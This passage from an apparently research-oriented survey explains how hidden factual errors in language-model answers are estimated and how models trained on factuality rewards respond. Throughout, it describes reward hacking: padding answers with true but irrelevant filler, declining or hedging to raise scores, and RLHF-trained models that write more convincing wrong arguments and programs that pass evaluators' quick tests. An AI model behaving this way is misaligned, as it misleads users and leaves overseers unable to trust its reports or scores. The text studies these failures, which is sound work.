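Researchers can also estimate how many errors a reviewer misses by planting errors in the text. If a reviewer finds 80 of 100 planted errors and 40 natural ones, those 40 are presumably about 80% of the natural errors, which makes about 50 natural errors in total. Planting is popular because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains, and planted errors are already labelled.

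The estimate is accurate only if planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. If the reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, the 40 natural errors found would imply a total of 200, not 50. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) therefore separates benchmarks whose errors arose naturally from those whose designers provoked or constructed the errors, and warns against comparing scores between the two groups.

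A study of newspaper errors suggests that a model can score much higher on planted errors than on real ones. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) sorted 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei into categories such as wrong names, dates and units, then planted similar errors in other articles. When asked to mark the wrong words without searching the web, GPT-5.4 scored 52.0% on the planted errors and 16.9% on 147 real ones. These are F-scores, which also reflect false alarms, so they are not measures of sensitivity.

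The planted errors were modelled on the real ones, and the real test included only errors that someone could fix by replacing words, so more complicated mistakes don't fully explain the gap. One likely reason is that the real errors had already got past the newspaper's editors. Hidden errors in a model's answers have likewise survived whatever checks came before, unlike errors that a program has just inserted.

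Researchers can also build the documents from facts they already know. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) uses templates to turn a database of invented facts into documents. A program can then grade every answer against the database, including answers to questions about things the documents never mention, where any specific reply is a fabrication. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 models fabricated answers to 1.19% of the questions about missing information, and other strong models did so for 5–7%. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models tested exceeded 10%.

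The researchers know everything that is true in these documents, so they do not have to guess what the grader missed. But the questions only require a model to find, count, compare or combine facts, or to recognise that one is missing, and never to explain why something happened. The method measures one kind of error very well, but it would be risky to assume that the same rate applies to the rest of an answer.

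### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct approach is to have experts check a random sample of everything the model wrote. The sample has to include claims that the verifier passed and text that the extractor skipped, since the hidden errors are in those two groups. Suppose the answers contain 10,000 statements and experts review 700 of them:

| Group | Statements | Reviewed | Found false | Estimated errors in the group |
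|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the verifier | 300 | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| Passed by the verifier | 7,700 | 400 | 16 | 308 |
| Never extracted | 2,000 | 200 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 96 | 688 |

The test would report 3%, but the estimated error rate is 6.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.2% to 8.6%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the passed claims, because for each error found there, we estimate about 18 more among the unreviewed ones. It therefore makes sense to spend most of the experts' time on passed claims, although this will seem less productive than reviewing flagged ones.

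*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of calculation but groups answers by the model's stated confidence. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the experts choose answers at random within each group and weight the results by group size. Reviewing only low-confidence answers would miss the confident mistakes.

The cardiology study's 3.2% is one of the few measured rates of hidden errors, but it applies to one verifier, one model and one set of guidelines. To estimate omissions, experts have to read whole answers and note what is missing.

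Random samples take a lot of work to check when errors are rare. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews from a major AI conference with the papers under review, without seeing the output of any automatic detector. They found 20 hallucinations, a rate of about 1.7%. That is too few to measure a detector's sensitivity precisely. If a detector caught 10 of the 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 30% to 70%.

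Experts miss errors too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues had two people re-examine summaries on which the original human labels and two language models disagreed. In 44 cases, both models had reported a hallucination that the original annotators had not, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43. The reviewers could see the models' reasons, which may have influenced them, but they did not always defer. They agreed with the models in only 27 of the 40 cases where the original annotators had reported a hallucination and both models had not. Nobody re-examined the summaries on which the annotators and both models agreed, so the review could not find any errors that all of them had missed.

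### Combining experts with automatic labels

A method called prediction-powered inference reduces the number of expert labels needed. It uses an automatic judge on all the text and a random sample of expert labels to measure how far off the judge is. In its simplest form, the estimate is

the judge's rate on all the text + (the experts' rate on the sample − the judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge flags 1.75% of 100,000 claims. Experts check a random sample of 1,000 of the 100,000 and find that 5.2% are false, while the judge had flagged 2.0% of the same sample. The judge's figure was 3.2 percentage points too low on the sample, so the estimate for all the claims is 1.75% plus 3.2 points, or 4.95%. This is slightly lower than the experts' 5.2% because the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of all the claims, which suggests that the sample contained slightly more errors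 than average.

The estimate can be accurate even if the judge is badly biased, because the expert labels correct for the bias. But the expert-labeled sample must come from the text under study. Lee and colleagues show that this type of estimate can be wrong when the labels come from a different set of answers, and they prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction in that case. That correction still works if the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

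How much work the method saves depends on how closely the judge agrees with the experts. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) reports that on one group of tasks, its version gave confidence intervals 85% as wide as those from human labels alone, compared with 91–93% for earlier versions. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) improves the estimate further by treating different kinds of question separately, which helps when the judge is better at some than at others.

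The judge reduces the need for expert labels least where errors are hardest to check. In the first example, where the judge raises no false alarms, catching 95% of the errors in names and dates would cut the number of expert labels needed for those claims by about 95%. For explanations, where it catches 20% of errors, the reduction would be only about 19%, and experts would still have to do most of the checking.

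## How models respond to rewards for factual accuracy

A model writes too many answers during training for experts to grade. One of the training runs described below produced about 15,000 long answers, containing around half a million claims. Developers therefore use an automatic verifier to train a model to be accurate, and the model learns to write whatever the verifier scores highly.

### From a score to a reward

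Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If three answers score 0.55 and a fourth scores 0.76, the average is about 0.60, so training makes the fourth answer more likely, whatever the reason for its higher score.

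The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) centres on factual precision, *S* supported claims out of *T* extracted, with 1 added to the denominator:

*S* / (1 + *T*)

An answer with six supported claims out of ten earns 6/11, or 0.55. The table shows how the reward changes with the model's response.

| What the model does | *S* | *T* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
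| Gives the original answer | 6 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Corrects the four unsupported claims | 10 | 10 | 0.91 |
| Deletes the four unsupported claims | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Makes those four claims too vague to extract | 6 | 6 | 0.86 |
| Adds ten true but irrelevant claims | 16 | 20 | 0.76 |
| Gives one safe fact | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Declines to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As with *F*1, correcting the errors earns the highest reward, but a model can do this only if it has already learned the right facts. The reward is a number and contains no facts about Ardenby or anywhere else, so at best, training makes the model more reliable at recalling facts it has already learned.

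A model needs no such knowledge to add filler claims, which are true but don't help answer the question. The padded answer still contains all four errors, but its reward rises from 0.55 to 0.76. With 24 filler claims, its reward would equal that of an answer without the errors.

In general, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current reward. A claim with a 60% chance of being supported would raise the expected reward if the current reward is 0.55, but lower it if the current reward is 0.86, in which case the model does better to leave the claim out. Adding filler almost always raises the expected reward because filler is almost certain to be true.

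Chen and colleagues put the 1 in the formula to avoid dividing by zero, but it also discourages very short answers and encourages padding. An answer whose claims are all supported scores 0.50 with one claim and 0.98 with fifty.

### A bonus for relevance

Chen and colleagues saw such padding in an early experiment for their paper, which they released in August 2025 and later published at the machine-learning conference ICML. When asked who Leon Wildes was, their model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what it is meant to measure.

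Their full reward has two more terms:

*S* / (1 + *T*) + λ log(1 + *S*) + μ*J*

The second term rewards detail. In the third, *J* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much these terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1. VeriScore originally took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for training, so the researchers cut the time to under five seconds by running many of its steps in parallel.

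They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 of its own most precise answers, then trained it with this reward. Its average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. The next table shows how changing the reward affected the results. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
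|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The most precise version had the lowest win rate. The researchers found more general statements in its answers that were true but less relevant to the question. Adding the relevance term to the precision-only reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%.

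The relevance bonus worked even though it is only 0.1, possibly because the original model's answers were long, averaging about 46 claims. Ten filler claims would raise the reward for an answer of that length by only about 0.09, so losing the bonus would cancel the gain. In the short example above, ten filler claims add 0.22, which is more than the bonus.

The number of unsupported claims per answer fell by half. Adding filler would not remove false claims, so padding does not explain all of the gain in precision. Some of those claims may remain in the answers but be too vague to extract. The researchers trained and tested the model with versions of VeriScore that used different language models but similar rules, and no human checked the results.

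Precision alone is a poor guide, as results from an older training method show. The researchers trained the model on pairs of answers collected in advance, one more precise than the other, instead of scoring new answers as the model wrote them. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as with the relevance reward, but the win rate was only 37.8%.

### Five methods on one model

Amatya and colleagues audited VeriScore as part of an attempt to reproduce five training methods, including the one by Chen and colleagues, which they call FactGRPO. The original papers used different models, data and measures. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and gave the resulting models the same tests, including 490 requests for biographies and 1,000 questions from SimpleQA.

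| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision on biographies | SimpleQA questions declined | SimpleQA questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 81.2% | 3.4% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 85.1% | 3.2% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 81.3% | 3.2% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 82.2% | 3.2% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 41.4% | 5.2% |
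| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0% | 4.9% |

No method was clearly better than the untrained model. Only two improvements were statistically significant, and both appeared after a filter removed irrelevant claims. One was in FAITH's precision, but it means little because FAITH's biographies shrank from 274 words to three. FAITH's developers had first fine-tuned it on short quiz answers, which probably explains the brevity better than the reward does. The other was a gain of 0.017 in FactGRPO's *F*1 on biographies, which is no longer significant if *K*, the target number of supported claims, rises from 20 to 23.

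FactGRPO also gave more wrong answers on SimpleQA, with the share rising from about 15% to 53% as the model stopped declining to answer. The reward didn't cause this, since the model declined just as rarely after the initial fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

KnowRL shows how a reward can lead a model to decline to answer. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1, and declining earns 1. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, an attempt earns 3*p* − 1 points on average, so declining scores higher on average whenever *p* is below two thirds. In four of the researchers' training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of questions. In another run, which followed the original paper's instructions more closely, the model's rate of declining stayed near 0.2%, so the outcome depends on the training settings as well as the reward.

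The trained model released with KnowRL scored 5.7% on 500 SimpleQA questions, up from 2.0% before training. But the score leaves out questions the model declined to answer, which rose from 10% to 93% of the total. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, and its wrong answers fell from about 440 to 33. A reader would see far fewer falsehoods, which is a real benefit on questions this hard, but the higher score wrongly suggests that the model knows more.

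The released FactAlign model gives better evidence of improved recall. On 190 prompts, it made about as many claims as the model it started from, but with 6% more supported claims and 19% fewer unsupported ones. The researchers' own smaller version of FactAlign, trained without part of the original data, got worse.

They found filler in about two fifths of the long responses from every method that still wrote full-length answers. FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version wrote that it had no information about him, explained what garden designers do, named some famous ones and added another apology. This response earned 0.93 for factual accuracy. A response that only stated the lack of information would have contained no claims to extract and earned 0. That version had no relevance bonus, but a bonus of 0.1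 would have been too small to make up the difference.

The reward clearly gives credit for filler, but it's less clear that training produced more of it. The filter removed about 1.4 supported claims from each of the untrained model's biographies and 1.1 from each of FactGRPO's. On general questions, it removed 4.0 from each of the untrained model's answers and 4.4 from each of FactGRPO's. Since the filter often removed relevant claims by mistake, these small differences could easily be noise.

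The results also can't refute Chen and colleagues, because the reproduction used only 400 training steps, about a tenth of the original number, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The reward barely changed during the run. In the first version, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, while the published gains were about 20 points on both. One might expect gains of about this size from a tenth of the training.

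The shorter run doesn't explain everything, though. Chen and colleagues reported that the initial fine-tuning alone raised precision on biographies from 25.9% to 36.5%. Amatya and colleagues used the released fine-tuning data, and precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. The papers must also differ in some other way, perhaps in scoring, since the untrained model scored so differently in the two.

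In a third test, Luo and colleagues trained models with a VeriScore reward to compare with their own method. Average *F*1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the changes for three Qwen3 models ranged from −0.7 to +1.7 points. Together, the three papers suggest that such rewards can reduce the number of unsupported claims, but that the gain depends heavily on the model and training set-up.

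### Leaving things out

A model can also avoid errors by saying less. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) studies this in image captions, where the checker can compare every claim with the picture. The researchers first had a judge give each caption a single score from 0 to 10 for accuracy and completeness, and instructed it to penalise false details more than missing ones. The captions became shorter, with fewer false details and more missing ones. The effect was strongest when the judge had no reference caption.

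Without a reference, the judge probably noticed fewer omissions. In a separate check of the same finished captions, an AI judge found an average of 0.80 missing facts per caption when it had a human-written reference and 0.44 when it did not. If the judge misses that many omissions during training, the reward does little to discourage them.

The paper's alternative reward is based on individual differences. A judge lists the ways in which the model's caption differs from a reference caption, checks each difference against the image and records the errors on both sides. False claims normally count as the most severe errors, followed by omissions and then matters of style. The weights given to these levels determine the balance between false and missing details:

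| Weights for style, omissions and false claims | False details per caption | Missing facts per caption |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

A developer who reported only the number of false details would naturally choose the last row, although its captions leave out almost twice as much as those in the first. An automatic judge produced these counts for 160 images, and human experts agreed with 87% of a sample of its labels.

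The researchers also added a penalty for systematic hedging. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "might be" and "hard to tell", and allows one for every 90 words. Each extra phrase cuts the reward by about 10%, so five would cut it by 39%. With the penalty, these phrases were about half as frequent.

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes similar problems in a medical model. An earlier version raised its score by adding rare clinical details, which made false statements more likely. Subtracting the share of claims that fail a check from the score is meant to discourage false statements, but Dou and colleagues warn that a model can exploit this penalty. It can add correct but unhelpful claims to lower the share, or become so cautious that it leaves out useful medical advice.

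Their system deals with excessive caution by applying the penalty only to answers that are already good. It first scores each answer between 0 and 1 for medical quality. An answer that scores 0.75 receives less than 1% of the penalty, one that scores 0.85 receives half, and one that scores 0.95 receives 99%. The model can therefore learn to give full answers before errors reduce its reward by much.

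The method could give a worse answer a higher reward if a model makes many errors. Suppose a fifth of the claims in each of two answers fail, after weighting. An answer with a quality score of 0.95 would lose almost 0.20 and end up with 0.75, while an answer with a score of 0.80 would lose only about 0.02 and end up with 0.78. This can't happen if no more than 8% of the weighted claims fail, and failure rates in the experiments were mostly around or below that level.

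To deal with padding, the system merges claims that mean the same thing and weights each remaining claim by how closely it matches a sentence in the answer, not by whether it helps the patient. Merging should stop the model from repeating itself, but a new, irrelevant fact in its own sentence could still receive a high weight.

Dou and colleagues compared the finished model with a version trained without the factual penalty. With the penalty, the share of claims that the verifier marked false fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the uncertain share fell from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, which tests medical answers against doctors' criteria, dropped slightly, from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate experiment, a fixed penalty cut errors about as much but severely reduced the quality of the answers. The gradual penalty therefore seems to prevent much of the excess caution, although all these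 results come from the model's developers.

### Keeping only what the model knows

A reward for the whole answer doesn't identify which parts were unreliable. Luo and colleagues try to teach models this directly with a method called calibration-aware generation. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, they use VeriScore to check the claims in each step. They label a step "reliable" if enough of its claims are supported and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to remove or soften anything that came from an unreliable step.

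The researchers train the model on these examples to label its own reasoning and keep mainly the reliable parts. It can still explore a doubtful idea, as long as it doesn't present the idea as fact in the answer. The smaller models then get further training from a stronger one.

Across five benchmarks, the method raised average *F*1 from 65.6 to 70.6 for Qwen3 8B and from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. Because *F*1 includes recall, the models couldn't have made these gains by saying very little. Training models to decline when unsure did much worse, scoring 30.2 for Qwen3 8B, but the comparison is unfair because *F*1 gives an answer of "I don't know" a zero, the same as an answer in which every claim is false.

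The labels also repeat VeriScore's errors, so the model learns to rate true but obscure facts as unreliable, and to rate a step as reliable when it combines two supported dates with a false explanation that the extractor skips. The method therefore trains a model to predict what VeriScore will mark as supported. This is close to predicting what is true for dates and names, but may be quite different for causes.

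### Honest uncertainty or hedging for the score

Softening a doubtful claim is often right. If a model writes that takings on Mill Street "may have risen somewhat" because it can't give the figure, the wording is honest. But a model that could give the figure might write the same sentence because it has learned that vague claims are less likely to be marked wrong, in which case the hedge only helps its score. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by counting words like "may", because the text is identical.

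*ClaimDiff-RL* instructs its judge to treat hedging as an error if the image clearly shows the answer and as acceptable if the image is ambiguous. The separate penalty for hedging phrases applies regardless of the image, so it can also penalize honest doubt. For questions without an image, testers need another way to find out what the model knows.

To check whether the model was vague about Mill Street because it was uncertain, a tester can ask for the figure directly, many times, without penalizing wrong answers. If the model gives a different percentage each time, its vagueness probably reflected real uncertainty. If it gives 12% nine times out of ten, it had a figure and left it out, though it might have done so only for brevity. The tester should therefore compare the model before and after training. A rise in vagueness on questions that the model answers consistently would suggest that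 the reward had trained it to hedge.

Dou and colleagues similarly compared Baichuan-M3's written claims with its internal knowledge, as estimated by tests. After training with the factual penalty, 44.9% of its false claims matched its internal knowledge, a higher share than before. They conclude that most of the remaining errors are honest, but 44.9% is less than half. Applying the same test to hedged statements would show how often the model's internal knowledge went beyond what it wrote.

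Testers can also check whether hedges predict errors. Experts could check 200 hedged claims and 200 plain ones, judging each hedged claim as if the model had stated it outright. The hedges help readers decide which claims to doubt if 60% of the hedged claims and 90% of the plain ones are true, but not if both figures are 90%. This test needs experts because an automatic verifier may skip hedged claims or accept them too easily.

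A third approach is to penalize hedging and see whether errors increase. If hedges marked real doubt, a model penalized for them should make more false claims or leave more out. In a small example, the hedging penalty for captions, hedging fell by half, while false details went from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts from 0.76 to 0.80. Neither changed much, which suggests that many of the hedges had been unnecessary. Researchers could run a similar experiment with written answers by training two copies of a model, one with a verifier that skips hedged claims and one with a verifier that checks them. If the first copy hedged more on questions that both could answer, the difference would come from the scoring and not from what the models knew.

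## Whether training moves falsehoods into less detectable forms

Besides hedging, a model that loses points for invented studies might learn to cite real studies that don't support its claims, or to write a plausible paragraph about causes with no sources. It might also become more accurate. A benchmark that mainly catches checkable errors would show an improvement in all three cases.

### Three outcomes behind one good score

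Suppose a model makes 10 checkable and 10 hard-to-check errors in every 1,000 claims. Its developers train it against a verifier, and the checkable errors fall to 2. The hard-to-check errors could also fall, stay the same, or rise. The last column assumes, as in the earlier example, that the test catches 95% of checkable errors and 20% of hard-to-check ones.

| | Checkable errors | Hard-to-check errors | All errors | Errors the test flags |
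|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 10 | 20 | 11.5 |
| After training: general improvement | 2 | 6 | 8 | 3.1 |
| After training: untouched remainder | 2 | 10 | 12 | 3.9 |
| After training: displacement | 2 | 18 | 20 | 5.5 |

The flagged rate falls by more than half in every case, even though the model in the last row is wrong as often as before. If its new errors were also subtler than the old ones, the test would catch fewer than a fifth of them, and the model would appear to have improved even more.

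Training can remove more checkable errors than it adds hard-to-check ones. If checkable errors fell from 10 to 2 and hard-to-check errors rose from 10 to 13, the total would fall from 20 to 15. Someone who never checks anything would be better off with the trained model, but someone who looks up every name and date might be worse off, because they would have caught most of the eight errors that disappeared and would miss most of the three new ones.

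The mix of remaining errors is a poor guide to whether training made hard-to-check errors more common. Their share of all errors grows from half before training to between 75% and 90% afterwards, even if the model makes fewer errors of both kinds. The ratio of content failures to reference failures in HalluHard also rose, but because of web search rather than training.

To tell the outcomes apart, researchers would have to count hard-to-check errors directly. They could train two copies of one model on the same questions for the same number of steps, rewarding one for avoiding checkable errors and the other for something unrelated to accuracy, such as clear formatting. The second copy is needed because almost any further training changes how a model writes. Experts would read a random sample of whole answers without knowing which copy wrote each one. They would report errors per claim and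 per answer, since training can change the length of answers. More hard-to-check errors in the first copy than in the second would be evidence of displacement.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10 and 18 errors per 1,000 claims, the experts would have to check about 3,400 claims from each copy. That would take about 280 hours per copy at five minutes a claim, the pace of the people who tested HalluHard's judge. Detecting a fall from 10 to 6 errors per 1,000 would take about 7,800 claims per copy. With harder questions, the experts could check far fewer claims. If the error rates were 10% and 18% instead of 1% and 1.8%, about 290 claims per copy would be enough, or somewhat more because errors in the same answer tend to occur together.

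### What economic theory predicts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a similar problem in economics, using a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. A factory that pays workers by the item has the same problem if it can count the items but can't easily judge their quality.

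In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Take the case of two tasks, one measured and one not. If the employer slightly raises the reward for measured work, the worker's effort on the unmeasured task changes by the size of the raise multiplied by

−*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²)

*C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. *C*₁₂ describes how much doing one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other. The denominator is positive under the model's assumptions, so the direction of the change depends on the sign of *C*₁₂. If *C*₁₂ is positive, a higher reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If it is zero, the unmeasured task is unaffected. If it is negative, doing one task makes the other easier, and the worker does more of both. These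 cases correspond to displacement, an untouched remainder and general improvement.

The same quantity determines how large the reward should be. When measurement is exact, the employer's best reward per unit of measured work is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂

where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Suppose both values are 1. If *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, or half of what the measured work is worth. If the ratio is −0.5, the best reward is 1.5. With strong enough competition between the tasks, the employer does best to pay a flat wage. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applies this reasoning to AI and warns that concentrating on the measurable task may make a system worse at the unmeasurable one.

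Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could similarly try leaving dates and citations to a separate lookup program and not rewarding the writing model for them.

What "effort" means is less obvious for a language model, which doesn't get tired but can only reason and answer at limited length. If a model uses its reasoning to confirm the date when Ardenby closed Mill Street, it has less left for asking whether something other than the closure raised the shops' takings. But a model that learns to read a study before citing it would probably get the 12% figure right and also notice that the study left out the bankrupt shops. Learning to recognise its own uncertainty might also reduce both kinds of error. The theory doesn't show which effect is larger.

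Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger argument. They assume that a good answer has more qualities than any evaluation can measure and that the model has limited resources to divide among them. From this and a few similar assumptions, they prove that an optimised model puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities. "Too little" is relative to an ideal model that divides its effort exactly as the developer would want, not to the model before training. If the ideal model made 4 hard-to-check errors per 1,000 claims, a model that went from 10 to 6 during training would still fit the theorem. Wang and Huang also accept that unmeasured qualities can "free-ride" on measured ones when the same work improves both, which reduces the shortfall without removing it. Their paper contains no experiment, and its main result is compatible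 with all three outcomes.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now far behind the best. It compared models on two tasks before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is designed to match people's judgements of a model's answers. In QuALITY, a reading test, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, a set of programming problems, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct and could run their own tests.

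After training, evaluators approved more answers, but barely more of the answers were correct. The table shows the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right.

| Task | What the reward imitated | Before training | After training | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | People's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY | Chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
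| APPS | A quick check with the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

These rates cover only the questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so a change in the number of wrong answers can't explain the rise. Less careful evaluation can't explain it either, because evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' work.

Training changed the errors. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, and evaluators often noticed its faulty reasoning about causes. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, its invented statistics more convincing and its causal fallacies subtler. The trained model's programs contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only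 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

This looks a lot like displacement, although the reading experiments don't test it directly. They rewarded answers that people would approve of, so they show that a model can learn to persuade, which is not quite the same as learning to replace one kind of error with another. The programming experiment comes closer to a direct test because its reward was an objective check that was easy to run. The model learned to pass simple tests, including ones it had not seen in training, but hardly improved on the complete set.

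Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often, so the harm seems to have come from gaps in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But for factual explanations, nobody has an equivalent of the complete set of tests.

Later work found that RLHF can also make misleading language more common. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of it before and after training, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On a benchmark called Marketplace, paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. The increases on two other benchmarks were much smaller, about 4% to 10%. The result is relevant because paltering is hard to check almost by definition. But training again aimed at satisfying users, and the rise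 in paltering doesn't show that it replaced errors that are easier to catch.

### When the reward mostly counts what an answer includes

Developers increasingly train models with rubrics, which list what a good answer to a particular question should contain. Another language model acts as the judge and awards points for each item. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a clear style. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults, and less than half of that required the judge to verify that statements were correct.

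Three leading models then compared medical answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. The next table gives their average ratings without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
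| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The rubrics gave few points for avoiding false statements, which explains these answers better than verifier error does. The answers came from a run with the better of two training verifiers, which had agreed with the three judges on 92% of rubric items.

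The lower rating for factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that individual claims became less reliable. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters during training, and the judges' instructions based the rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 3 for three or four errors. If an answer grew from 20 claims with one error to 60 claims with three, its error rate would stay at 5% while its rating dropped by two points.

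Other figures in the paper support this explanation. Among answers to the same question, those that earned more points for content tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to those points (−0.008). The trained model also met slightly more of the rubric items that required correct statements, 39.1% compared with 36.2%. Much of the damage may therefore have come from longer answers, as with the filler claims that precision rewards encourage. The extra falsehoods in each answer would still harm readers, but they need not have moved into a less detectable form.

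Mahmoud and colleagues also report evidence against such a shift. They collected 53,447 cases in which the training verifier gave credit for a rubric item and all three judges refused it. In these cases, the verifier had accepted an item that the answer only partly met, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a loose match to the topic. With the weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, undeserved credits rose from 39% to 65% of newly earned credits on medical questions. But the mix of the verifier's mistakes hardly changed during training, so the model was exploiting the same weaknesses more often without moving on to subtler ones.

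If training always pushed errors towards the hardest ones to catch, the mix of errors should have changed. However, the categories describe how the verifier went wrong and don't measure how hard a falsehood is to expose. The method also can't find errors that the verifier and all three judges missed, and displaced errors would most likely be among them.

Better verification helped in these experiments. With the stronger verifier, undeserved credits stayed between 15% and 21% of new credits on medical questions, and overall quality declined about half as much as with the weaker one. Each setting had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

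### A reward for citing papers that exist

A small student project at Stanford comes closest in design to the displacement experiment. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer medical questions with references. A program looked up every reference in two catalogues. The model earned points for each real paper, lost twice as many for each invented one, and received a fixed penalty for answers with no references. The reward did not depend on whether a paper supported the claim it was cited for.

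On 40 new questions, the share of invented references fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number per answer rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. The model named many more papers that exist. It also named more articles in famous journals, which it had probably seen mentioned more often.

This habit made the citations less relevant when the models were asked how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes. The original model had cited a study on that subject, but the trained model cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. A catalogue search would confirm that those papers exist, but they don't answer the question. In the terms used earlier, the trained model avoided reference failures but risked content-grounding failures.

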